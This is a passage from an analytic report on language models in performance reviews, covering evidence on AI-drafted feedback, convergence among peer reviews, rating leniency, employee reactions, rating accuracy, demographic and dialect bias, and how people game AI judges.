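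The drafts raised the share of answers that received a comment by 10.8 percentage points. In the records that include timings, this share was about 22% without a draft and 32% with one. Three experts compared 105 pairs of comments, matched by question and grade, without knowing which had come with a draft. They preferred the comment from the draft condition in 62% of pairs, usually by a small margin and because it was more specific, and the other comment in 4%. Students rated the two kinds about equally useful, at 3.48 and 3.47 out of 5.

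Assistants spent about 11 seconds longer per answer when they had a draft from the model, partly because they commented more often. They also had to check what the model had written. Boston Consulting Group, by contrast, claims a 40% saving in writing time for its reviews, though a short homework comment is a different task from an annual review. Assistants also used the drafts less over time, in 60% of their comments on the first assignment with drafts available and 34% on the last. One assistant said that late in the semester, when other work was pressing, they stopped reading the drafts and just graded.

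The model's drafts in this experiment were probably specific because it had the student's actual work. A model given only a manager's three notes would lack that detail. Annual reviews are also compulsory at most firms that hold them, so any gain there would be fuller reviews, or comments between reviews, which managers now skip.

### Do reviews become more alike?

Academic peer review offers the best data on uniformity, because several people judge the same paper and some conferences publish their reviews. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to list every criticism in each review and match those shared by reviewers of the same paper. He measured overlap as the number of shared criticisms divided by the length of the shorter list. If one reviewer raises five problems, another raises eight, and they share one, the overlap is 20%.

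The average overlap between reviews of the same paper rose from 12.0% for ICLR's 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Reviewers still raised a little over seven problems each. But someone who read all three reviews of a paper learned less, because the third added only 5.46 problems that the other two had missed, down from 6.12.

To test whether similar phrasing had made the criticisms easier to match, Gusev had a model polish pairs of human reviews from before 2023, which raised their overlap by only 0.5 points. In the reviews for 2026 and 2027, two reviews that a detector flagged as model-written overlapped by 4.5 points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Much of the convergence therefore seems to be in what reviewers criticise. It is harder to say how much of it language models caused, because the detector also flags many human reviews that a model has only polished, and reviewers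 who use models may differ from those who don't. Overlap also rose among unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Models could still plausibly contribute, since *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that reviews written entirely by AI lack the diversity of perspective found in human ones.

In a workplace, the counterpart of several reviewers is the group of colleagues who comment on the analyst. If four of them each ask a model to expand a hasty sentence, her manager may read four paragraphs about her "collaborative approach" and take them for four independent opinions. The loss is easy to calculate for ratings. When n raters make errors that correlate with each other at ρ, averaging their ratings is worth as much as averaging

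n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four raters with unrelated errors count as four, but if their errors correlate at .5 they count as 1.6. Reliability would appear to improve in that case, because the raters agree more often. Validity would not.

A manager's reviews of ten people can also become too similar to help anyone choose between those people. In the Harvard Business Review article *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews*, Dellarocas (2026) argues that this is already happening because text written with AI converges on one fluent, confident tone. He thinks readers are losing the ability to tell careful evaluation from generic praise by how it is written, while the evidence behind the reviews remains as patchy as before. He gives no measurements, but the argument is persuasive because a clumsy review at least alerts readers that the manager may have had little evidence.

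### Do ratings rise?

If a model drafts a kinder review than the manager would have written, the manager may raise the rating to match. Early evidence from peer review is consistent with this. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a detector on the 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and estimated that reviewers had used AI for at least 15.8% of them. On a scale of 1 to 10, scores in AI-assisted reviews averaged 0.14 points higher than those in human reviews of the same papers. The gap was 0.45 points for papers that another human reviewer had given the lowest score.

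Small shifts in scores can matter near a threshold. Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers on topic and on their other scores, and found that borderline papers with one AI-assisted review were accepted 4.9 percentage points more often than those with none. For an employee between a rating of 3 and a 4, a similar shift could decide a bonus. But the study cannot rule out that lenient or hurried reviewers were more likely to use ChatGPT, and the reviews were written in late 2023 with models that are now long out of date.

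A newer and much stronger study found almost no effect. At ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Average scores were 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and the senior researchers who supervised the process rated them very slightly better.

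The experiment compared policies, and many reviewers did not follow theirs. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Of those allowed limited use, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. The two groups therefore differed less in their actual use of models than the policies intended, which would shrink any effect. The result supports the fairly narrow claim that letting people use a model for comprehension and wording leaves their scores about where they were. The outcome may be different when a model writes the whole review. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a finding that ratings in fully generated reviews cluster together and fail to separate good papers from bad ones, a pattern psychologists would call centrality in managers' ratings.

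Whether an evaluator sees the draft before or after choosing a rating probably matters too. Mahinpei and colleagues showed assistants the draft only after they had chosen a grade, because the course instructors feared that the assistants would defer to it. In 3.9% of cases, the assistants said they would have graded lower after seeing the draft, often because it identified an error they had missed. A draft based on the work itself can evidently lower a rating, which is unlikely when the draft is based on a manager's kind notes.

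### How do employees react?

When a manager visibly puts effort into a review, he shows the employee that he paid attention to her. If she learns that a model wrote it, she may conclude that he did not, even if every sentence is accurate. Experimenters can isolate this reaction by keeping the feedback the same and changing only what they say about who wrote it.

Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026), in *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, gave 192 Hungarian employees the same imaginary feedback, which praised the employee for meeting deadlines and asked for more attention to joint discussions. The researchers told one group that the supervisor had written it personally and another that he had sent AI-generated text unchanged. The second group felt worse about the feedback than the first and expected it to do less for their motivation, performance and relationship with the supervisor. A third group,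 who believed that the supervisor had written the feedback and then refined it with AI, reacted about as well as the first. Reactions to AI text that the supervisor had reviewed and approved generally fell in between.

Employees thus seem to care more about who made the judgement than about who chose the words. The evidence is thin, though. The participants were volunteers who imagined a review with no consequences, and only 64% could correctly say afterwards how the supervisor had produced it.

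In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) measured how AI feedback affected real work, using software that predates today's chatbots. A large financial services company randomly assigned 265 employees to feedback from either AI or human managers. It also randomly varied whether employees believed the feedback came from AI or a manager, so some received AI feedback under a human's name. Feedback that actually came from AI raised job performance by 12.9% compared with managers' feedback, apparently because it identified more mistakes and suggested more corrections for each. Believing that feedback came from AI lowered performance by 5.4%, though the drop was smaller among employees who had been with the company longer. Employees who believed the feedback came from AI also trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs to AI.

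Taken at face value, these numbers are a reason for employers to use AI without disclosing it. Tong and colleagues recommend explaining the system to employees instead, and concealment is risky. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trust someone less after he admits to using AI, and less still if somebody else exposes him, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Many employees already suspect their managers of using AI, so a manager who says nothing may still lose some trust. A manager who wrote the judgement himself and used a model for the wording can say so with little harm, if the Hungarian result holds outside the laboratory.

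People may respond differently when AI replaces the boss altogether. In one of the studies that HKUST's *AI Managers May Be Efficient. Do Workers Trust Them?* (2025) describes, 400 US employees imagined working as delivery drivers under either an AI system or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring. Across the studies, workers trusted the AI much less than a human manager, even when both made the same decisions.

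People can trust a model's reviews less without resenting them more. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes workers whose AI manager, trained on human-defined rules, rated them lower than human managers did and paid them substantially less. The workers did not feel unfairly treated, and they stayed motivated. Under human managers, workers considered a rating unfair when it fell below their own view of their competence, but under the AI their sense of fairness did not depend on that gap. Perhaps a low rating from a machine feels less insulting because people take it as fact. The workers' acceptance is convenient for employers, but it is not evidence that the ratings were right. It also removes a safeguard, since employees who don't feel wronged are unlikely to challenge a mistake.

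### Looking for evidence instead of phrasing

The analyst's careful self-assessment and her manager's careful review were informative because they were hard to fake. Evidence that a reader can check is valuable even when it is easy to write down, and Dellarocas proposes basing reviews on such evidence. He would have models search for the memo in which an employee corrected a flawed assumption, rather than write a paragraph about her "strategic thinking." He suggests asking them to find examples where the employee changed the direction of a project or helped someone solve a technical problem. Managers and promotion committees would then read the memo itself.

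Citi's tool also gathers material from the firm's systems, but it turns that material into a narrative, while Dellarocas's version keeps the sources visible. For the claims analyst, a search might find a February message in which she pointed out that a new form was sending simple claims to the specialists' queue. Only her review could include that message, whereas the phrase "proactively cleared the backlog" could describe many people in her department.

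Dellarocas attaches several conditions. Every item must link to its source, and the employee sees the collection first and chooses what goes into her review. Employers should draw on formal work such as design documents, proposals and project retrospectives, not private messages or casual conversation, and AI should never produce the rating.

He reports no trial of the idea, and parts of it conflict. He wants to exclude casual exchanges, but he also imagines AI mapping influence across email threads and meeting transcripts to find the people who help others, and much of that help happens in those exchanges. Any search will also miss work that left no written trace, such as the analyst's afternoon with the furious client.

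Letting employees choose which episodes go into a review protects them from surveillance, but it also weakens the evidence. Suppose two employees each face 50 difficult decisions in a year, and the strong one handles half of them well while the weak one handles a tenth of them well. The strong employee has about 25 good episodes to choose from and the weak one has about five. If the form asks for five, both can fill it with real, well-documented successes, and a committee would see no difference between them even if it checked every link. To tell them apart, the committee would need some episodes the employees did not pick, such as a random handful or the five largest claims each one handled, whatever the outcome.

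## How accurately do language models rate people's work?

After a committee gathers its evidence, someone must still choose a rating, and products such as Rippling's already have software suggest the first one. Few jobs have an independent measure to check that rating against, so experiments use simple tasks with a correct answer or treat a panel of experts as the standard. The results depend heavily on what information the model has. A model can rate more accurately than people do when it has a measured sample of someone's output and the figures for everyone else, but it is no better than they are at telling good performance from bad when it has little more than a name.

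### Chief executives

Rilke and Sliwka ran three studies with GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and gave it stronger evidence in each successive study. In the first, the model rated the 2024 performance of every chief executive in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The prompt gave only the executive's name, the company and a five-point scale, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

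The researchers tried two scales. One used the usual labels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". The other divided S&P 500 chief executives into fifths, from 1 for the worst 20% to 5 for the best 20%. With the labels, the model gave 61% of the executives a 3 and nobody a 1. The second scale is a stricter test, because by definition a fifth of the executives belong at each level. The model put 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth, which is one person out of about 500, and 3.4% in the next fifth. It used the top rating more often on the second scale than on the first, so the average rating was higher.

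Human raters tend to give more varied ratings when they compare several people at once, so Rilke and Sliwka also had the model rate executives in random groups of three or five. Its ratings spread out, but mostly upwards. Even in groups of five, it put only 0.8% of executives in the bottom fifth.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest, but did not test, that the model learned this pattern from its training text, since people who write about business leaders are mostly positive and avoid harsh judgements. Some of the clustering may occur because a rater who knows almost nothing about an executive's year will make the smallest errors on average by guessing the middle. But that does not explain why the model put 47% of the executives in the top two fifths and under 4% in the bottom two. The true ranking is unknown, so the study can show that many ratings were wrong but not which ones.

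### Job applications of known quality

In the second study, Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini write 540 short applications for three entry-level jobs, each at a randomly assigned quality level from the bottom 20% to the top 20%. One bottom-level applicant for a business analyst job "used Excel a bit", while a top-level applicant had improved forecast accuracy by up to 15%. A separate session of the same model then rated the applications without being given the intended levels.

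When the model rated applications one at a time on the labelled scale, it gave the lowest rating to 0.2% of them. Most of the worst fifth got a 2. It chose the intended level for about 35% of all applications, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. When it rated them in groups of five on the scale of fifths, it gave the lowest rating to 19% and chose the intended level for about 56%.

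Most of this gain in accuracy came from rating applications in groups. On the labelled scale, the model's ratings were on average 0.75 levels away from the intended ones when it rated applications one at a time, and 0.51 levels away when it rated them in groups of five. On the scale of fifths, the averages were 0.68 and 0.53. The scale of fifths therefore made the distribution look right without making individual ratings much more accurate. An employer who checked only that a model's ratings were evenly spread could easily accept a system that put many people in the wrong fifth.

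Grouping probably helps because a weak application looks weaker beside a strong one. But grouping also makes a rating depend on who else is in the group. Rilke and Sliwka drew their groups at random, but an insurance company would probably submit its staff team by team, so a good analyst in an excellent team might get a 2.

The applications are also unusual evidence because GPT-5-mini both wrote and graded them. It wrote the "bottom 20%" applications to be weak, and when grading them it may simply have detected the signs of weakness it had put in. A real applicant can be unsuitable and still write well.

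Models also tend to favour their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had several models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common, and then compare the versions. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own résumés. Preferences between one model's text and another's were less consistent. The researchers reduced the preference for a model's own text over human text by 17% to 63%, either by telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé or by combining its vote with those of smaller models.

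A single model wrote all the applications in Rilke and Sliwka's study, so this preference could not have given one an advantage over another. It may still have raised all the ratings, which would explain part of the leniency. It could also change how employees rank in an office where some use the employer's model and others write for themselves.

### Typing workers with measured output

The third study is the only one of the three with a true measure of performance. Its data come from an experiment that Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) describe in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, 780 workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images. The images were split into ten pages of ten, and each page had a time limit of 17 to 25 seconds. The average worker got 42.5 images right,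 with a standard deviation of 15.5.

Other people on the site acted as supervisors. In the part of the experiment that Rilke and Sliwka reused, each supervisor saw one worker's score on one randomly chosen page and the distribution of all workers' scores. The supervisor then gave the worker a rating from 0 to 100, which was supposed to reflect the percentage of images the worker had typed correctly over all ten pages. Half of the supervisors also knew that their rating would decide the worker's bonus, at two cents a point. The researchers paid the bonus, so supervisors lost no money by rating generously.

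Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information about the same 260 workers, once with the bonus rule and once without it. They then estimated how ratings depended on the page score. For a worker who got 3 of the 10 images right, a page score of 30%, their estimates give:

- supervisors without a bonus: 17.0 + 0.603 × 30 ≈ 35
- supervisors with a bonus: 17.0 + 12.7 + (0.603 − 0.072) × 30 ≈ 46
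- the model, with or without a bonus: 20.2 + 0.525 × 30 ≈ 36

The supervisors' generous ratings earned this worker about 21 cents extra. The model gave almost the same rating whether or not money depended on it.

A rating of 36 may look too high for someone who got 30% right. But one page is a small sample, and this one may have had a short time limit. About half of the variation in page scores comes from real differences between workers, and the rest comes from luck and the time limits. The best estimate therefore lies about halfway between the worker's page score and the average for everyone, as it did for the cautious supervisor in Prendergast and Topel's model. The model's ratings follow this rule almost exactly:

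rating = 42.5 + 0.525 × (page score − 42.5).

For a page score of 30, that gives 35.9.

Rilke and Sliwka found that, after allowing for how misleading each page was, the model's errors were 8.9 points smaller than those of supervisors without a bonus and 12.6 points smaller than those of supervisors with one. The supervisors without a bonus made larger errors than the model even though they were not lenient on average. Their ratings averaged 43.2, close to the workers' true average of 42.6. Their errors cancelled out in the average, but two supervisors who saw the same page score could give very different ratings. The page score explained 27% of the variation in the supervisors' ratings and 99% in the model's. Most of the model's advantage therefore came from its consistency, and only part came from the bonus not affecting its ratings.

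Employers can also make ratings less generous by paying supervisors for accuracy. In Kusterer and Sliwka's study, supervisors' ratings averaged 51.5 when a bonus depended on the rating, and 46.7 when supervisors were also paid for accuracy. The most generous supervisors, as measured by how they divided money with another worker, spent longer on the task and rated more accurately, although Kusterer and Sliwka had expected them to inflate ratings most. A manager's concern for staff may therefore make ratings more accurate, and an employer who automates ratings to remove favouritism could lose some of that benefit.

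### Why the model did better with the typing workers

The table gives the percentage of people or applications that GPT-5-mini put at each level when it rated them one at a time.

| Who or what the model rated | Scale | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Labels | 0.0 | 0.4 | 60.6 | 36.8 | 2.2 |
| Chief executives | Fifths | 0.2 | 3.4 | 49.3 | 33.6 | 13.5 |
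| Job applications | Labels | 0.2 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 40.8 | 23.7 |
| Job applications | Fifths | 10.0 | 9.1 | 12.4 | 40.1 | 28.5 |
| Typing workers | Labels | 7.7 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 17.7 | 5.8 |
| Typing workers | Fifths | 22.3 | 17.3 | 15.8 | 22.3 | 22.3 |

The distribution is close to 20% at each level only in the last row, where the model had the worker's score and the average and spread of all workers' scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average and spread are enough to calculate that the worst fifth of workers got fewer than about 30 images right. For the chief executives, the model had the number of people who belonged in the bottom fifth but no measure for identifying them.

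The model needed a clear standard as well as the measurements. When it rated typing workers on the labelled scale, it gave more than half of them a 3. It could identify who had typed more, but it wasn't given the number of images a worker had to get right to "meet expectations".

The hypothetical claims analyst closed 640 files last year. To rate her as accurately as the typing workers were rated, a model would need to be told how many files her colleagues closed and what her employer considers a good year. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if the files were similar. The typing workers all did the same task, and the supervisor saw a page chosen at random. The analyst may get the hardest files because she is good at them, and a model that compares totals would then consistently underrate her.

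An employer with data as clean as the typing scores hardly needs a language model, because a spreadsheet can do the same job with the formula above. The experiment shows that GPT-5-mini can combine a few numbers sensibly and without leniency, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can judge a year of mixed work. The human raters were also strangers doing a small online job, while a real manager usually has a good deal of information that the model lacks. GPT-5-mini was a small model even when Rilke and Sliwka used it. A stronger one might well have more information about chief executives, though it would still need a standard to rate them against.

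### Agreement with experts about written work

Much office work is harder to measure than typing but produces text that someone can judge. *From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) compared ratings from GPT-4, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3 with those of human raters on 744 pieces of written work from two studies. It judged both against the consensus of a separate panel of experts. The highest correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' was .62, compared with .50 for the pooled ratings of the human raters.

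The best model was somewhat more accurate than a group of people, but it would still put almost three in ten pairs of work in the wrong order. If ratings follow a bell curve, a model with a correlation of .62 will agree with the experts about which of two randomly chosen pieces is better 71% of the time. The group, with a correlation of .50, will agree 67% of the time, and tossing a coin would give 50%.

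The .62 is also the highest figure among several models, so an employer cannot assume its own model would match it. Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. A model that rated every piece exactly one point higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them. An employer could use such a model to choose the best three reports, but not to decide who falls below the standard for a bonus.

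Li and colleagues also found that models were more consistent than people. Consistency is useful because much of a human rating depends on who gives it, but a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### Halo effects

In the 2024 version of the study, Li and colleagues tested only GPT-4 and found that, like human raters, it was prone to the halo effect. In the 2026 version, they report a 35.6% decline for GPT-4 in a test of resistance to this bias, while newer models were barely affected.

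Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Context*, found a similar difference between models and a larger one between text and pictures. They had models rate fictional applicants for three jobs on ten questions about competence, then added irrelevant material. This was either a paragraph about a hobby or social media pictures in which the face stayed the same and only the setting changed. The pictures affected ratings more than the hobbies, which most models largely ignored. The clearest exception was a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 3.1 points off the total score of applicants whose hobby was singing.

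These models are now old, and the experiment concerned hiring, but the result is still a reason to keep photographs out of performance ratings, especially since HR systems often display one beside the employee's record. An impression that comes from the work itself would be harder to keep out. If the analyst writes one brilliant memo, a model may also rate her teamwork higher, and nobody could be certain that the higher rating was wrong.

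### Ratings that a model can guess

A model can agree with experts without having evaluated the work. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 58 journal articles by staff at the University of Sheffield's Information School. The school rates its own articles to decide which to submit to the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. Two colleagues review each article, and a senior team agrees on the final rating.

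The researchers gave the national assessment's criteria to two versions of ChatGPT and to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and had each model score each article from 1 to 4 30 times. The average scores correlated positively with the school's ratings, moderately for ChatGPT and more weakly for Gemini. But the models did about as well when given only the title and abstract as when given the whole article. The researchers conclude that the models were guessing the scores.

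A guess of this kind can be useful, since an abstract usually does describe what is valuable about a paper, but it depends on how the author presents the work. The nearest equivalent in a performance review is the self-assessment. If a model can rate the analyst just as well from her opening paragraph alone, it has probably made little use of the rest. Employers could run the same check on their own systems by removing most of the evidence and seeing whether the ratings change. It would also be worth running on the 744 pieces of work in Li and colleagues' study, because a correlation of .62 could result from either careful reading or good guessing.

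The models also rarely gave low scores. Gemini gave a 3 in 95.2% of the 1,740 runs in which it read the articles as PDFs, so its scores were highly consistent but almost useless for telling articles apart. When ChatGPT-4o read the full text, it gave each of the three articles at the school's lowest level an average above 3. The school's levels don't correspond exactly to the models' scores, so comparing rankings is fairer, but the levels overlapped in the rankings too. One article at the school's second-lowest level averaged 3.77, higher than several at the top level.

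Langfeldt and colleagues read a sample of the written reports to find out why. In one case, the school's reviewers thought a study might be useful where the authors had done it, but nowhere else. Gemini's report included some limitations but also praise for the study's "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Authors usually explain why their topic is important and rarely write that it interests no one else. A reviewer who knows the field can make that judgement, but a model that relies on the article has mostly the authors' reasons to go on. A manager has the same advantage over a model when he reads about a "critical initiative" that he knows the company has abandoned.

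The models' reports were also long and general. ChatGPT wrote an 800-word review of one 180-word abstract. When it had only the abstract, it sometimes criticised authors for leaving out details that were in the full paper. It also suggested improvements to articles it had given the top score. An employee who received a report like this might find it hard to tell which criticisms had affected her rating.

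The study covers one department, whose staff had chosen their best articles. The researchers collected the scores in March 2025 with models that are now well behind the newest ones. Newer models may miss less in long documents. In Li and colleagues' study, newer models gave better ratings than older ones, so the same improvement is plausible here.

### Gender, race and dialect

A model can be accurate on average and still be unfair to one group of people. Researchers usually test for this by giving a model two texts that differ only in one detail, such as the name at the top. Most of these tests have been about hiring, where employers have used software the longest.

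Studies have found gender bias in both directions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a study by Rozado of 22 models and 70 professions, in which nearly every model preferred female candidates. Another study found a modest preference for women, and a third found a preference for men. The direction may depend on how the researcher frames the task and on gendered language in the job description. An employer therefore can't tell from published studies which gender its own system favors.

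The evidence on race is more worrying. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares groups using an impact ratio, which is the rate at which one group gets good scores divided by the rate for the most successful group. If 50% of the most successful group scored well and 39% of another group did, the ratio would be 0.78. Under a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. GPT-4o's ratio was almost exactly 1 for gender but 0.77 for race, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio for race was also 0.77. When the researchers considered gender and race together, every language model they tested fell below 0.80.

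A low ratio does not prove bias, because candidates in different groups may have had different qualifications. But the researchers' own scoring system was more accurate and kept every ratio at about 0.91 or above, so accuracy does not seem to require such gaps. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own system doing well in that comparison.

Signs of status can also affect a model's ratings. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that in an experiment with more than 1,000 economics papers, models could tell good papers from bad ones, but rated the same paper higher when it carried the name of a prominent male author or an elite university. A second experiment, with nine models, found that some biases almost disappeared from the scores the models gave but reappeared in the probabilities they assigned to each possible score. For example, a model might give two papers a 7, but its next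 most likely score might be an 8 for one and a 6 for the other. In a workplace, the equivalent of an elite university might be a well-known former employer or an "outstanding" rating from last year.

Models may also describe people differently depending on their identity, which matters because most managers use them to write reviews rather than to score people. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), models described candidates whose résumés were identical except for cues to identity. In one set of results for GPT-3.5, a very old model, words about warmth made up 5.6% of the adjectives for Hispanic women and 3.9% for Hispanic men, while words about agency (acting and taking charge) made up 17.0% for the women and 18.5% for the men. These differences are small, and they were reversed for Black candidates in a second set of results.

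*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) reports a related experiment on essay feedback from six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feedback on essays with male cues was more abstract and used more academic vocabulary, at least in the two models that the researchers examined closely. They also ran the same 300 essays again unchanged and measured how much the feedback varied. This control is important because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. An employer could copy the method by swapping the names and pronouns in a few hundred old reviews and comparing the resulting differences with those from rerunning the original reviews.

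A name swap would not catch everything, because the person who writes the prompt can also affect the output. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that models respond differently to phrasing more common among women than to phrasing more common among men, and one of its examples is a performance review. Two managers who ask for a review of the same employee could therefore get drafts of different complexity. Software engineers' requests for code review might also contain gender cues. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) found that models' comments varied with such cues, but the size and direction of the effect differed between models.

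Dialect is harder to remove than a name because it appears throughout a person's writing. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world and measured how strongly they associated negative adjectives with speakers of different dialects. For African American English, the associations were elevated in all ten models when the speaker was a possible roommate, and in nine when the speaker was a neighbour. Neither situation involves work, but employers can't safely assume that the association is absent from performance evaluations.

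Models also tend to replace the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 17,479 sets of matched texts, built from tweets by native speakers, and found that models favour standard English even when the user writes in African American English. If the analyst writes in that dialect and asks a model to tidy her self-assessment, the result may no longer sound like her, but if she leaves it as it is, a model that rates it may mark her down. The researchers reduced the bias by adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, but an employer that rents a model from a supplier usually can't do this.

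Rilke and Sliwka recommend rating people in groups because it made ratings more accurate. But the finding in the title of *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) suggests that comparing people can make dialect bias worse. The 540 applications could not have revealed this, since one model had written them all in much the same English. An employer that rates people in groups should therefore test for bias in groups too, because testing one person at a time may miss it.

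These experiments vary gender, race and dialect but largely leave out disability. Disability could matter more in a performance review than in hiring, because a review often counts output over a year. If the analyst spent three months on medical leave, a model given her 480 closed files but no record of her absence will compare her with colleagues who worked all twelve months.

### Work that the tests leave out

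Typing, job applications, short written tasks and journal articles all have one author and a finished product that a rater can read, but much of what managers value does not. For example, when an analyst trains two colleagues, the results appear in the colleagues' work. No rater in these experiments had to decide how much of one person's success was due to someone else.

The closest attempt is *From Tasks to Traits* (2026), in which researchers recorded 363 people in brief online group discussions, transcribed the discussions and had language models infer each person's personality. A transcript does preserve some teamwork, such as who answered a question or brought a quiet colleague into the conversation. But the discussions were simulations with no shared work to finish, and personality is not the same as contribution, since a difficult employee may contribute more than a sociable one.

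Judgement is also hard to test, because its quality may become clear only much later. Suppose the analyst refuses in October to pay a large, routine-looking claim because the repair invoice seems odd. By December, the file records a delay and an angry complaint from the client. A model that reads it for the annual review will find two points against her. Her manager may know why she refused and trust her reasons, or he may think she is being stubborn. If investigators discover the following summer that the invoice was forged, her rating for the year will already be on record.

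## How do people change their work when a model judges it?

The claims analyst who refused to pay a suspicious invoice ended the year with a delay and a complaint on her file. If she knows that a model will rate her from that file again next year, she may pay the next suspicious invoice, which would improve her record but make her work worse. Gaming means raising a score without raising the performance it stands for. Tests of a model's accuracy can easily miss gaming, because most of the people in those tests produced their work for human readers.

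### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples is an insurance company that wanted staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when the company paid too little but seldom when it paid too much, so new staff soon learned to pay when in doubt.

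The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how rewarding a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of a job. In their model, pay encourages effort and also directs a worker's attention among her tasks. Suppose the analyst spends t₁ hours closing files and t₂ hours checking them for fraud, and earns a bonus of α₁ and α₂ for each hour's results. She chooses her hours to maximise

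α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂),

where C is what the effort costs her. An hour costs her the same whichever task she spends it on, so she gives all her time to the task with the higher bonus. If nobody can measure her checking, α₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for closing files ends the checking. An employer who needs both may do best to pay a fixed wage, as long as people will put in a reasonable effort without a bonus.

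Real employees have consciences and habits, so they rarely switch so completely. But some go beyond neglect and cheat. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. They also suggest dividing work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. An insurer could pay one employee a bonus for clearing simple claims and another a salary for handling disputes.

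Gaming can raise an employee's score while lowering the value of his work. Suppose a customer service employee works ten hours. Each hour he spends solving customers' problems produces 3 units of value for the company and earns him 1 point. Each hour he spends padding records, perhaps by splitting one enquiry into several entries, produces no value and earns him 2 points. If he solves problems all day, he earns 10 points and produces 30 units of value. If he spends four of those hours padding instead, his score rises to 6 + 8 = 14 points and the value falls to 18 units.

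With h hours of padding, his score is 10 + h and his value is 30 − 3h, so

value = 60 − 3 × score.

Among people with the same ability who work the same hours, the one with the highest score is now the least useful. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law.

Language models change this example in two ways. They can score case notes that nobody previously had time to read, so an employer can reward more of the job. But employees then have a larger number of rewarded tasks to spend time on instead of the work that is still unmeasured. Employees can also use models to write the padding. If the employee produces four hours' worth of it in a few minutes, he can solve problems nearly all day and still score about 18. The company then loses hardly any work, but it can no longer tell from his score how much he did.

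### Working for ChatGPT or for a person

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people work differently when a machine judges their work. In November 2024, they paid 208 people in the United States to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They told 105 of these people, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would judge the captions, and the other 103 that a graduate student would. Neither group knew about the other. Throughout the task, the screen displayed a reminder of who would judge the captions.

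Every caption could earn up to three points each for being interesting, effortful and accurate. Participants received $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture among captions with the same kind of judge. Expecting a lenient judge therefore gave nobody a reason to work less. Afterwards, both ChatGPT and three graduate students graded all the captions.

| Average per caption | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
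|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 229 | 251 |
| Time in seconds | 94 | 85 |
| Share containing pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| ChatGPT's grade, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Graduate students' grade, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote more in less time and pasted text about twice as often. Almog and colleagues treat pasting as a sign of outside help, though they can't tell from it which tool someone used. Only 13 participants admitted to using something like ChatGPT. When participants could earn $1 by correctly guessing whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 predicted that it would. The doubling in pasting may depend on a small number of people, because 26 participants pasted in at least 18 of the 20 rounds and must account for more than 70% of all pasted captions.

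The argument for using a model as the judge is that it costs less. ChatGPT graded every caption for $11.67, plus a day of a researcher's time to write and run the program. The three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total. Three human grades therefore cost about $1.56 per caption, while ChatGPT's grading cost less than a third of a cent.

### Did the captions get worse?

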